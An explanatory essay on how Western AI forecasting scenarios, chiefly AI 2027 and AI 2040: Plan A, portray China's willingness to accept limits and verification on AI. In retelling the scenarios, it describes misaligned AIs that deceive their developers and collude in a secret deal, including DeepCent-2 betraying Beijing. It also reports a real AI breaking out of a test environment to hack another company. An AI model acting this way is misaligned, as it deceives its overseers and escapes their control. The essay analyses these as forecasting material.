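# How Western AI scenarios portray China's willingness to accept limits on AI

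## Which scenarios are these, and what does "accepting limits" mean?

Since 2024, Western researchers, companies and think tanks have published scenarios of advanced AI, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how AI and politics could develop together. The best-known ones describe a contest between the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI systems, and China, whose companies follow some months behind. The stories lead towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Much of what happens on the way depends on whether China's leaders would agree to limits on their AI programme, which limits they would accept, and why.

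Four texts come up most often. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, as Lawfare reported. It is more an argument than a story, but its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, describes a sequence of events in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP, or "the Party") realizes what AI can do and makes an enormous effort to catch up. A deal comes only once the United States is clearly going to win.

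*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It tells its story almost month by month, up to two alternative endings. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to the Axios article *First look*.

The other two appeared in 2026. On 14 May, the AI developer Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper built around two short sketches of that year. The American and Chinese presidents were meeting at the time, a coincidence Fudan University noted in its account of that spring. In July, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040*, whose full title includes the words "Plan A".

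| Text | Author | Date | Purpose | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Warning, with a recommendation | Races to catch up; takes a deal once it cannot win |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and four co-authors | April 2025 | Forecast | Pools its AI research, steals an American model, seeks a treaty in vain |
| *2028* | Anthropic | May 2026 | Warning, with a recommendation | Falls 12 to 24 months behind, or stays level through loopholes; signs nothing in either case |
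| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Recommendation | Accepts an American offer of joint limits with mutual inspection |

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

The purpose column matters because a scenario's purpose determines what would count as getting China wrong. A forecaster claims that Beijing would act in a certain way, while someone recommending a plan needs to show only that Beijing could act that way.

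*AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. It predicts that in the middle of 2026 China's leader will drop his old suspicion of software companies and begin to nationalise AI research. That date has passed, so readers can now check the prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year for the decisive breakthroughs, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The passage that bears most directly on limits, in which Chinese overtures to Washington about an arms control treaty fail, is set in that later period, in August 2027.

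Situational Awareness is a warning, and it treats an all-out Chinese effort as a planning assumption, like one a general staff makes about an enemy. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what the CCP intends. He allows that the Party might decide AI threatens its rule and smother the industry with regulation, but he doesn't want to count on it. His assumption may be prudent, but it is not an estimate of what Chinese leaders will probably do.

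Anthropic calls its two scenarios hypothetical and uses them to argue for tighter restrictions on chip sales to China. Chinese leaders make no decision about limits in either scenario. Anthropic comes closest to the subject when it says a large American lead would give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and other issues, but it doesn't describe how Beijing would respond. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it describes, which is a reason to check its account of them against other evidence.

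In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project presents Plan A as what should happen, and as "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending the right course is worthwhile even if the audience probably won't listen. Low odds of the plan happening therefore don't refute it. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual *AI 2040* authors put those odds at 3 to 15 percent. He adds that, by their own analysis, the agreement would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

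Those first figures are for the whole plan, including Washington's part, so they don't show how likely Beijing would be to accept if an American president made the offer. The plan does treat Beijing's acceptance as plausible, not just possible. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably. The plan therefore assumes wise American policy and forecasts how China would respond to it. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply stipulate the political change on which the policy depends. His objection applies to the American half, which the plan openly assumes, but judging the Chinese half requires evidence about China.

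Some writing on the subject does not address whether China would accept limits. The think tank CFG offers Europe's policymakers five scenarios that explore how different assumptions play out, and it says they are not predictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might be designed and ended, assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It argues that states willing to negotiate limits would probably share that fear. This assumption is reasonable for drafting a treaty, but it takes for granted that states are willing to accept limits, which is in doubt.

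### Chips, models and assumptions

Nearly every argument about China's position begins with compute, the processing power that companies need to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The compute gap between the United States and China is wide. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo et al.) gave China about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, counting smuggled and older foreign chips.

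The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The United States leads in models and China trails, so they are called the leading state and the trailing state here. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the gap in models at around seven months and adds that even a small change in this figure may change a state's incentive to sign. Anthropic attributes the small gap in models, despite the large gap in chips, to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, access to data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

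Export controls are government rules that restrict sales abroad, here mainly American rules on advanced chips and the tools for making them. They already constrain Chinese AI, but the United States imposes them, whereas the limits that matter in these scenarios are ones a state accepts. In practice, discussions of the two overlap. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

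Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove these models' safeguards, and no government can recall them, so they would remain available even under an agreement on future models.

The last term, mirror-imaging, is the mistake of assuming that a foreign decision-maker reasons, fears and values things as the analyst would. The debate over Plan A contains a small example. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* treats the plan as a claim about what ought to be done and doubts that it would work. A reply defending the plan concedes that the case for Chinese consent would weaken considerably if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The word "realise" presupposes that the gap could be fatal, so a Chinese leader who had considered that idea and rejected it would seem not to have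 noticed the danger.

### From a hotline to a moratorium

"Limits" covers any restraint a state accepts on its AI. These restraints differ enormously in how much the state gives up, and they can be ranked from least to most demanding.

The least demanding limit is an incident hotline, which does not oblige either side to train a smaller model or show anyone a data centre. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American wording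 does not mean that the two sides discussed superintelligence as defined above.

An exchange of testing methods would require a little more. American and Chinese testers would show each other how they check whether a model's safeguards work. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in one such check that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Each side would learn something about the other's weak points, and neither would have to change its models.

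The next kind of limit is a ban on a particular use. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no provision for inspections, but it illustrates how a state can give up one application of AI while continuing to build whatever AI it likes.

A capability ceiling restricts the AI itself. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies in both countries keep training models, but only in monitored data centres and only up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling for some years at about the level of the most gifted humans. Such a ceiling is of little use without verification, which is how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. In Plan A, verification means tracking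 chips from the factory onwards, gathering them in licensed data centres and admitting the other country's auditors.

The strictest limit is a moratorium, such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a halt to further advances towards superintelligence until it could be developed safely, and chip tracking would verify the halt. The draft lists leaks of sensitive information through verification and losses to industry among the drawbacks.

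*AI 2040* includes a similar option called Plan S. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's summary of the scenario by hardlyworking1, the scenario's authors prefer a ceiling because a full pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and because the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret. They hold this view loosely. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

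A government's willingness to accept one measure is weak evidence that it would accept a stricter one. It can agree to a hotline and still intend to build the strongest AI it can, whereas a ceiling on AI would let a rival's inspectors into its best data centres and, if it were behind, end its chance to overtake. Before the two governments' September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to share their worries about loss of control, meaning AI that humans cannot direct or stop, but warned in the same passage against expecting a treaty.

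The order of the rungs also doesn't hold for everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a short story in which the United States owns about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and has a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows, and the resulting agreement places most of the monitoring on the United States. China can easily accept a severe limit in this story because the United States bears it. A government might well refuse to share its test results and still favour a ceiling that mainly binds its rival.

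### Who rules China

The Party ranks above the state, and the Party's head, the General Secretary, is the most powerful person in the country. Xi Jinping has held the post since 2012. He is also the state president, the title foreign governments use when they receive him.

The Politburo, made up of about two dozen senior officials, ranks below Xi. Its seven-member Standing Committee is the top leadership. The State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang, is the government proper, and its ministries draft regulations, run industrial policy and conduct diplomacy. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the State Council.

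Scenario writers include little of this structure. *AI 2027* depicts a General Secretary, and hawks and doves who press their views on the leadership. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, the American president proposes a joint regime "and China agrees". Treating China as a single actor does little harm when the proposal is a hotline. But a ceiling with foreign auditors would affect the companies that the ministries regulate, the army's plans for AI and the Party's control of information, and it is hard to imagine anyone below the Standing Committee approving it.

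## What do AI 2027 and other race scenarios have Beijing think?

*AI 2027* goes further into the reasoning of China's leaders than the other well-known race scenarios do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors date each Chinese decision and usually give a motive and a figure for the balance of computing power. They measure computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. The invented companies OpenBrain and DeepCent stand in for the leading American and Chinese AI companies.

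### From suspicion of software to a national effort

In AI 2027, China's General Secretary commits in mid-2026 to an AI push he had been avoiding. He had hoped to concentrate on manufacturing and spare China what he saw as American post-industrial decadence, but hawks in the Party now warn that China can no longer ignore the race. AI 2027 mentions nothing that he hopes to gain from AI, such as economic growth or a stronger army. He acts because he is afraid of falling behind, and that fear accounts for most of what Chinese leaders do in the rest of the story.

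In AI 2027, China has the equivalent of about 3 million H100s by mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the extra 1.5 million, Huawei's chips supply 800,000, smuggled chips 450,000 and legal imports the rest. The chips China makes itself are about three years behind the best ones from Taiwan, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's.

The General Secretary responds by pooling the country's AI resources. AI companies begin by sharing ideas, and by the end of the year they share trained models and divide work between their data centres. The best researchers will eventually move to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. Almost half of China's AI compute goes to the companies' collective, led by DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to Tianwan. According to a footnote, the share isn't higher because some companies had already ordered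 chips for other purposes and don't want to hand everything over. This is one of the few places in the scenario where anyone in China resists the leadership, but the resistance fades and the share of new chips going to Tianwan passes 90 percent by the end of the year.

Pooling does not improve DeepCent's weaker models, which are holding back its research. Chinese intelligence therefore plans to steal OpenBrain's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Its officers expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leaders could take Agent-1, the current model, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent, or wait for something better and risk being unable to reach it. They decide to wait, and in February 2027 they order the theft of Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The thieves use an insider's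 login to copy it in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours.

Washington retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because 40 percent of China's AI compute is now at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain still has twice DeepCent's compute. Up to this point, AI 2027 describes no discussion in Beijing of an agreement to restrain AI.

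### The debate of August 2027

That discussion begins in August 2027, once AI systems are doing most of the research on both sides. Chinese leaders conclude, as the Americans have, that small differences in AI now will become critical military gaps later. They also see that China is behind. It has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent and American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but its AI makes research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times faster. Washington has just tightened its export controls and caught the last Chinese spy inside OpenBrain, so the gap is more likely to grow than shrink. China's one advantage is centralisation, with three-quarters of its AI compute now going to DeepCent.

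In AI 2027, two factions in Beijing argue over what to do. The doves want to try harder to steal model weights, perhaps by getting someone physically into a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC produces more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Neither faction argues for limits. AI 2027 covers limits in a single sentence, in which China has a "natural interest" in an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere.

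The sentence leaves out who made the overtures, what they offered and what China would have given up. AI 2027 describes the American side more fully, with diplomats asking whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI undermined deterrence, and whether both could halt research if an AI went rogue. It attributes no such worries to Chinese officials in August. Beijing wants a treaty because it is losing the race, and that reason would disappear if its prospects improved.

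In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins the demand, along with India, Israel and Russia. Meanwhile, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots are stoking American hostility to AI, as they have for years. AI 2027 doesn't say how sincere the Chinese demand is.

### What Beijing wants in the two endings

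A committee of OpenBrain executives and American officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and each result leads to a different ending.

In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary is desperate for a slowdown that binds both sides. He understands that a sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also persuaded him that AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and he is "genuinely scared". He offers "unprecedented concessions", which AI 2027 doesn't list, in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president why he should stop when he is winning, and the race goes on.

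In this passage, a Chinese leader is more willing to accept limits than anywhere else in the scenario. But the General Secretary comes to fear AI and defeat at the same time, so readers can't tell whether fear of AI would have moved him if DeepCent had been level with OpenBrain, or whether fear of defeat would have been enough without the safety researchers.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shelves Agent-4 and loses its lead, so by December 2027 the two countries' AI systems are about equally capable. The president has meanwhile transferred other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, five times what DeepCent has. AI now does all the research, so brilliant Chinese researchers can no longer make up for missing chips. Chinese leaders fear that the United States will gain an insurmountable lead. They want a mutual slowdown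 and are considering war if they can't get one. This is a more precise claim about Beijing than the one in August, because the leaders' interest in limits now depends on the position they expect to be in rather than their current one.

Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but nothing comes of the talks. Neither government wants to be seen as giving in, and neither is convinced that technical checks would expose cheating by the other.

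In January 2028, DeepCent begins to suspect that its own model is misaligned in the way Agent-4 was. In the race ending, the same danger makes the General Secretary ask for a pause, but here the Party gambles. It orders DeepCent to adopt a quick remedy that seems promising, since slowing down unilaterally would mean falling further behind. The two reactions are compatible, because in both endings China's leaders would stop only if the Americans stopped too. In February, the American president is offered a compromise as one of his options and rejects it in favour of "We win, they lose".

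Chinese leaders turn down only one specific proposal themselves. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats say they could prove that the latest Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned if they had access to its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do agree to run a set of American-designed tests in their own data centres, but the tests fail to detect DeepCent-2's misalignment.

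### Who makes the bargain of July 2028?

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 depends on a secret deal between DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, and Safer-4, the American superintelligence. DeepCent-2 proposes the deal and admits that it cares nothing for China. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because it and its American partners are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet. The Party never hears of the offer, so the deal is not a forecast of what Beijing would accept.

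The terms follow from DeepCent-2's goals, which are to have computing power and interesting research problems forever, and not from anything a Chinese official wants. An AI with these goals values a share of distant galaxies highly and the government in Beijing not at all, which no Politburo would do.

The Party sees a decoy, a peace treaty that appears to give both countries practically everything they want. The treaty requires them to replace their chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the Party's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and the Party's rule ends in a bloodless coup followed by elections.

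The Party's acceptance of the decoy is therefore the only evidence of its own reasoning. This is a large concession, since a country that can run only a jointly designed AI no longer has its own AI programme. AI 2027 attributes both governments' decision to the AIs' compelling case that verification would work, unease about the speed of progress, and public support. Seven months earlier, the same Chinese leaders had found verification unconvincing. They changed their minds largely on the advice of a system that was betraying them, so their signature is weak evidence of what a Politburo would agree to on its own judgement.

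The slowdown ending is also less of a forecast than the rest of the story. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible, and then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. The race ending also includes a treaty, which the AIs write. In 2029 the two governments celebrate an agreement to replace their systems with a shared successor. The misaligned AIs have designed this successor for themselves, and it kills almost everyone the following year.

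In either ending of *AI 2027*, while Chinese leaders still make their own decisions, they seek or support limits on AI three times between August and December 2027, each time without success. Washington is the main obstacle to a treaty, at least until both governments let AI decide for them.

### Bargaining from an American lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also has Beijing accept terms out of weakness, but only once it sees that it has lost. According to *AGI as National Security*, an anonymous summary of the essay, China's best chance of catching up would be to steal the weights of an AI that can do AI research by itself, just before progress accelerates. In this scenario, the United States responds with a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, a coalition of democracies and a nonproliferation regime modelled on the one for nuclear weapons.

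Beijing's bargaining power depends on when it negotiates. In *AI 2027*, it asks for a treaty while it can still do serious harm, so it has something to trade. Aschenbrenner's Beijing negotiates when it has little left to offer except its acquiescence. But a government that sees defeat approaching might fight first, and the hawks in *AI 2027* recommend this over Taiwan. Aschenbrenner evidently sees the danger too. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on his essay, he wants nuclear deterrence against strikes on American data centres.

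Anthropic's *2028* paper instead portrays Chinese leaders as driven more by ambition than by fear. It says the Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, while the army's strategists see AI as a way to catch up with and then surpass the American military. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

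Anthropic's argument is mostly about what a close race does to companies and governments. When models are nearly level, companies in both countries feel pressure to release them without proper safety work, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large American lead eases that pressure in the United States and gives Americans more influence over safety practice in China. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China does not match the leading American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

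But if Chinese leaders want to lead in AI as badly as Anthropic believes, they might resent rules written by the country that had stopped them from leading. They would also be under more pressure to skip safety work, since they would be trying to catch up.

Anthropic's view is also hard to test because of how it reads Chinese statements. It takes Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages as evidence that export controls work, and it suspects that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. Both readings may be correct, but if complaints and dismissals both count in favour of the controls, public statements can't show whether they work. The evidence has to come from what Chinese companies buy and build.

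### A China with time on its side

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* alone over three Sundays. He warns that it is thinly researched and its endings are weak. It is still a useful contrast to *AI 2027* because it comes from the same circle of forecasters but portrays Beijing very differently.

In Dean's scenario, the Politburo starts to worry in late 2026, much as it does in *AI 2027*. American companies are making more money from better AI and spending it on improving their AI further. The Chinese leadership fears that it may never break into this cycle, but is unsure what to do. The prevailing view in Beijing had been that China's factories and electricity would win in the long run. After a year of faulty software for Chinese chips, the leaders see how far behind they are, and they raise government spending on the chip supply chain from about $40 billion a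 year to $120 billion, or 3 percent of the national budget. The money goes to a dozen or so companies that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Chinese hackers target ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of those machines, and leave the scenario's equivalents of OpenBrain alone for now.

By 2029 this has become a strategy. China builds power stations and robots on an enormous scale and bets that it will eventually make chips cheaply too. In 2032 it has 200 million robots to America's 40 million. By 2034 a Chinese company pays $500 for the computing power of one H100, while an American company pays $2,500.

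Who wins depends on the speed of takeoff, the period between AI that can do all of a company's programming and superintelligence. If takeoff is fast, the United States gets to superintelligence first because it has more chips, then loses control of its AI. If takeoff is slow, China's factories have time to make a difference. At a summit in late 2033, the two governments agree to keep humans in charge of military AI and to ban certain uses in biology and chemistry. Both cheat, and each knows from its spies that the other is cheating, which Dean calls "a very stupid situation".

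He doesn't say what either leadership hoped to gain from the summit. Both sides break the agreement from the start, so they most likely wanted it to reassure the public or buy time. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Chinese leaders ask for limits that they badly need the other side to keep.

China then moves ahead, and the United States turns to sabotage. China responds by blockading Taiwan, builds a superintelligence in 2035 and puts it in charge of nearly a billion robots, and the United States surrenders. Dean never has Washington ask for a pause as it declines. In *Please don't win the AI race*, which also reverses the roles, China is about six months ahead and refuses to discuss AI governance, while Congress begins to see that a war might be winnable now and hopeless later. The trailing United States fights or considers fighting in these two stories, whereas the trailing China of *AI 2027*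 steals, threatens and negotiates. These are too few stories to prove a bias, but writers who find it natural for China to seek a treaty when it is behind might ask why they don't expect the same of the United States.

### Assumptions that evidence could test

The order of events and the reasons each author gives for Chinese decisions are a better guide to these stories than the dates. *AI 2027* has AI take over programming in March 2027. Members of the AI Futures Project had already revised their views more than once when a later update moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to an earlier date.

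Three assumptions run through most of these texts:

- China's leaders come to see advanced AI as decisive for national power and spend accordingly. Dean expects them to triple support for the chip industry by the end of 2026, and *AI 2027* expects most new AI chips to go to a single project. Budgets and Party directives that treated AI as one industrial technology among several would count against this.
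- The leadership acts as a unit. Dean advises other scenario writers to think mostly about companies when they imagine the United States and "mostly about the leadership" when they imagine China, unless they know the country better. Cases in which ministries, companies or the army delayed or altered an AI decision from the top would count against it.
- Fear of the rival comes before fear of AI. The General Secretary of *AI 2027* takes fright at misaligned AI only when he is already losing, and Dean's summit covers weapons and misuse but not loss of control. Anthropic reports that more Chinese researchers are worried about safety but that practice lags: only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Warnings about loss of control from the top leadership, at a time when it felt confident of China's position, would count against this assumption.

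Anthropic expects the compute gap to widen, while Dean projected that China would narrow it by about 30 percent a year and be mass-producing chips on its own 7-nanometre-class machines by the end of 2027. He now gives a schedule that fast only about a 30 percent chance. Production figures for 2027 should show which forecast is closer. The direction of the gap directly affects whether Beijing has reason to expect defeat.

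The scenarios also differ on how much a short lead is worth. In *AI 2027*, a lead of two or three months is enough to make Beijing desperate, and in Dean's story a four-month lead wins the contest. Anthropic instead describes a continuing struggle for advantage with no finish line. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a reason to doubt that even superintelligence would be decisive. Nuclear command systems can run without connecting to outside networks, and an attack that disabled most of a country's missiles could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. A reader of Dean's story objected similarly that the losing side could deter the winner with a few cheap and terrible weapons. Chinese leaders have much less reason to accept limits on AI if they trust their nuclear forces to protect them from a rival's superintelligence, and Chinese military writing should show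 whether they do.

The scenarios also differ on what Beijing does when it sees that it is behind. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner expect it to cooperate if the American lead is large enough. *AI 2027* expects it to request a treaty while also resorting to theft and threats of war, and Dean expects it to respond by building up its own industry. These expectations can be compared with Beijing's behaviour before and after each tightening of export controls. New concessions in talks would support Anthropic and Aschenbrenner, while larger subsidies and an unchanged negotiating position would support Dean.

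*AI 2027* also makes a claim about Washington that is missing from most discussion of China's willingness to accept limits. It predicts that Beijing will propose serious limits and that an American president will reject them because the United States is ahead. If China proposed a verified pause while it was behind and the United States refused, that would support the prediction. If an American president proposed such a pause and Beijing refused, the scenario would be wrong about both governments.

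## Why does Beijing say yes in AI 2040: Plan A and other scenarios built around a deal?

In the race stories, Beijing asks for limits and Washington refuses. *AI 2040: Plan A* instead has an American president who wants a deal and has to win China over. According to the AI commentator Zvi's summary in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI is obviously the main political issue by 2028, the presidential candidates compete with bold plans for it, and the winner puts one into effect in 2029. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

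In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes nearly everything in the scenario apart from its main recommendations as a prediction. Readers can therefore judge China's agreement to the deal like any other forecast.

### Fear, disruption and an enforced tie

In Astral Codex Ten's account, China's leaders agree because they think AI is moving too fast, see it disrupting society, and cannot rule out a catastrophe. They also know they are losing the race, so a tie that both sides enforce would be an improvement for them.

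Fear of catastrophe is the least secure of these motives. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't currently take loss of control very seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as both remain true. The scenario therefore depends on them changing their minds within about three years. He thinks accidents might persuade them, such as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

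China's leaders wouldn't have to become very frightened, however. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government must be very sure of the danger to refuse to run a superintelligence even if nobody could catch it, but can be much less sure if it only has to hold back while its rival verifiably does the same. Plan A requires only this lower level of certainty from Beijing, at least while inspections work.

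Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Players representing the United States and China have agreed to shut down AI in a fair number of them, but usually too late, after an AI has already gone rogue. About ten other games began with both governments already interested in a deal like Plan A, so they tested whether a deal would work, not whether China would want one. The games show that informed players find a sudden Chinese turnaround believable. They are much weaker evidence of what Chinese officials would do, because those officials would bring their own view of the danger.

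Any government would worry about social disruption, but Plan A would only spread it out. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that the change would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Even so, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by 2036–37. A Chinese leader who mainly feared unemployment might prefer to restrict the use of AI at home, which would not require American inspectors.

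The argument depends mostly on the enforced tie. By 2029 in the scenario, the United States is well ahead in both models and compute, and its compute advantage will widen its lead in models. China can expect to lose power unless something stops the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises three doubts about this, any one of which, if correct, would be enough to remove China's motive here. The American lead, which the paper puts at about eight months, may shrink. A lead of that size may not bring dominance. Even if it would, Chinese leaders may not expect it to, since their country already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else.

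Kokotajlo accepts that Beijing may go on thinking it can catch up "well into the future". He still considers Washington less likely to want a deal, because a country in the lead can easily believe that all is well. Whether trailing states generally behave as he expects is a historical question. His account of Beijing depends on its leaders believing that they can't catch up, and that belief could be wrong or come too late.

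### What China agrees to

Neither government trusts the other, so each must find the agreement worth keeping even if it expects the other to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two begin with the supply of new chips. The few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that can make them are all in the United States, China, or places that one of the two can strongly influence. The two governments order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check.

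They then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are so large and use so much electricity that hiding them would be difficult. They trace most of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The owners move these chips to licensed data centres, which the scenario calls "whitesites". Auditors from the other country can see what the machines there are doing.

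The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo points out that inspectors could use a cruder method today, visiting every data centre and touching the chips to confirm that they are cold. In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries install their system.

The deal asks for a good deal more than access to data centres:

| Subject | What China gives | What China gets |
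|---|---|---|
| New chips | American inspectors in its chip factories | Its own inspectors in the factories that supply American companies |
| Existing chips | Their locations, and audits by the United States | The same information about American chips |
| Research | Publication of what its AI companies do in their research data centres | The methods of American companies, which are ahead |
| Data centres built after the deal | American power to disable or destroy them | The same power over new American data centres |
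| Total compute | Acceptance of a continuing American lead | An end to the runaway progress that could turn this lead into dominance |

The power to destroy data centres is a safeguard in case the deal collapses. Without it, the two countries would resume the race with several more years' worth of chips and might reach superintelligence in a month instead of a year. To arrange this, Kokotajlo suggests either making new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country, or having each country build its new data centres next door to the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

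Beijing's main gain from the deal is the publication of research, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession. But he also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies and already gets most of their methods. If he is right, publication is worth less to Beijing than it seems, and Washington would be giving up secrecy it has largely lost already.

The search for existing chips could also miss smuggled ones, which are the most likely to be missing from honest sales records. Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Beijing could then want a deal, declare every chip it knew about and still fail to convince Washington. For this reason, he thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and he would either enforce them properly or repeal them.

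Agreeing to limits on AI models also commits China to further agreements. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's within ten years. Enforced parity in AI models would then do little to reassure Beijing. The two governments therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that everyone can monitor.

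Around 2040, once researchers are confident that AIs reliably share human goals, governments give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups. China's leader still runs day-to-day policy. Giving up that final say would be the largest concession in any of these scenarios for a party that commands its own army. The argument for it is that the remaining dangers would come from people. That is a reason for humanity to want the change, but not obviously a reason for the Politburo to give up its last means of holding on to power.

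### Would a secret project pay?

An easy way for Beijing to say yes would be to sign a deal and then cheat. Kokotajlo's team worked through a case in which the Party builds a secret AI centre beneath a hydroelectric power station, and calculated how the centre would get electricity and smuggled chips.

*AI 2040* argues that cheating would achieve little because a secret project would have too few chips. Its hidden centre has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them work on AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the compute available to open research. Progress depends heavily on compute, so the project advances slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports that even a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips, the most that inspectors might miss, would need more than a decade to reach a decisive breakthrough,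 and the open projects are supposed to be far ahead by then.

To win, the secret project must both avoid detection and progress fast enough. According to a passage of the scenario that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, the chance of doing both is less than 10 percent, and the attempt "would not be worth taking".

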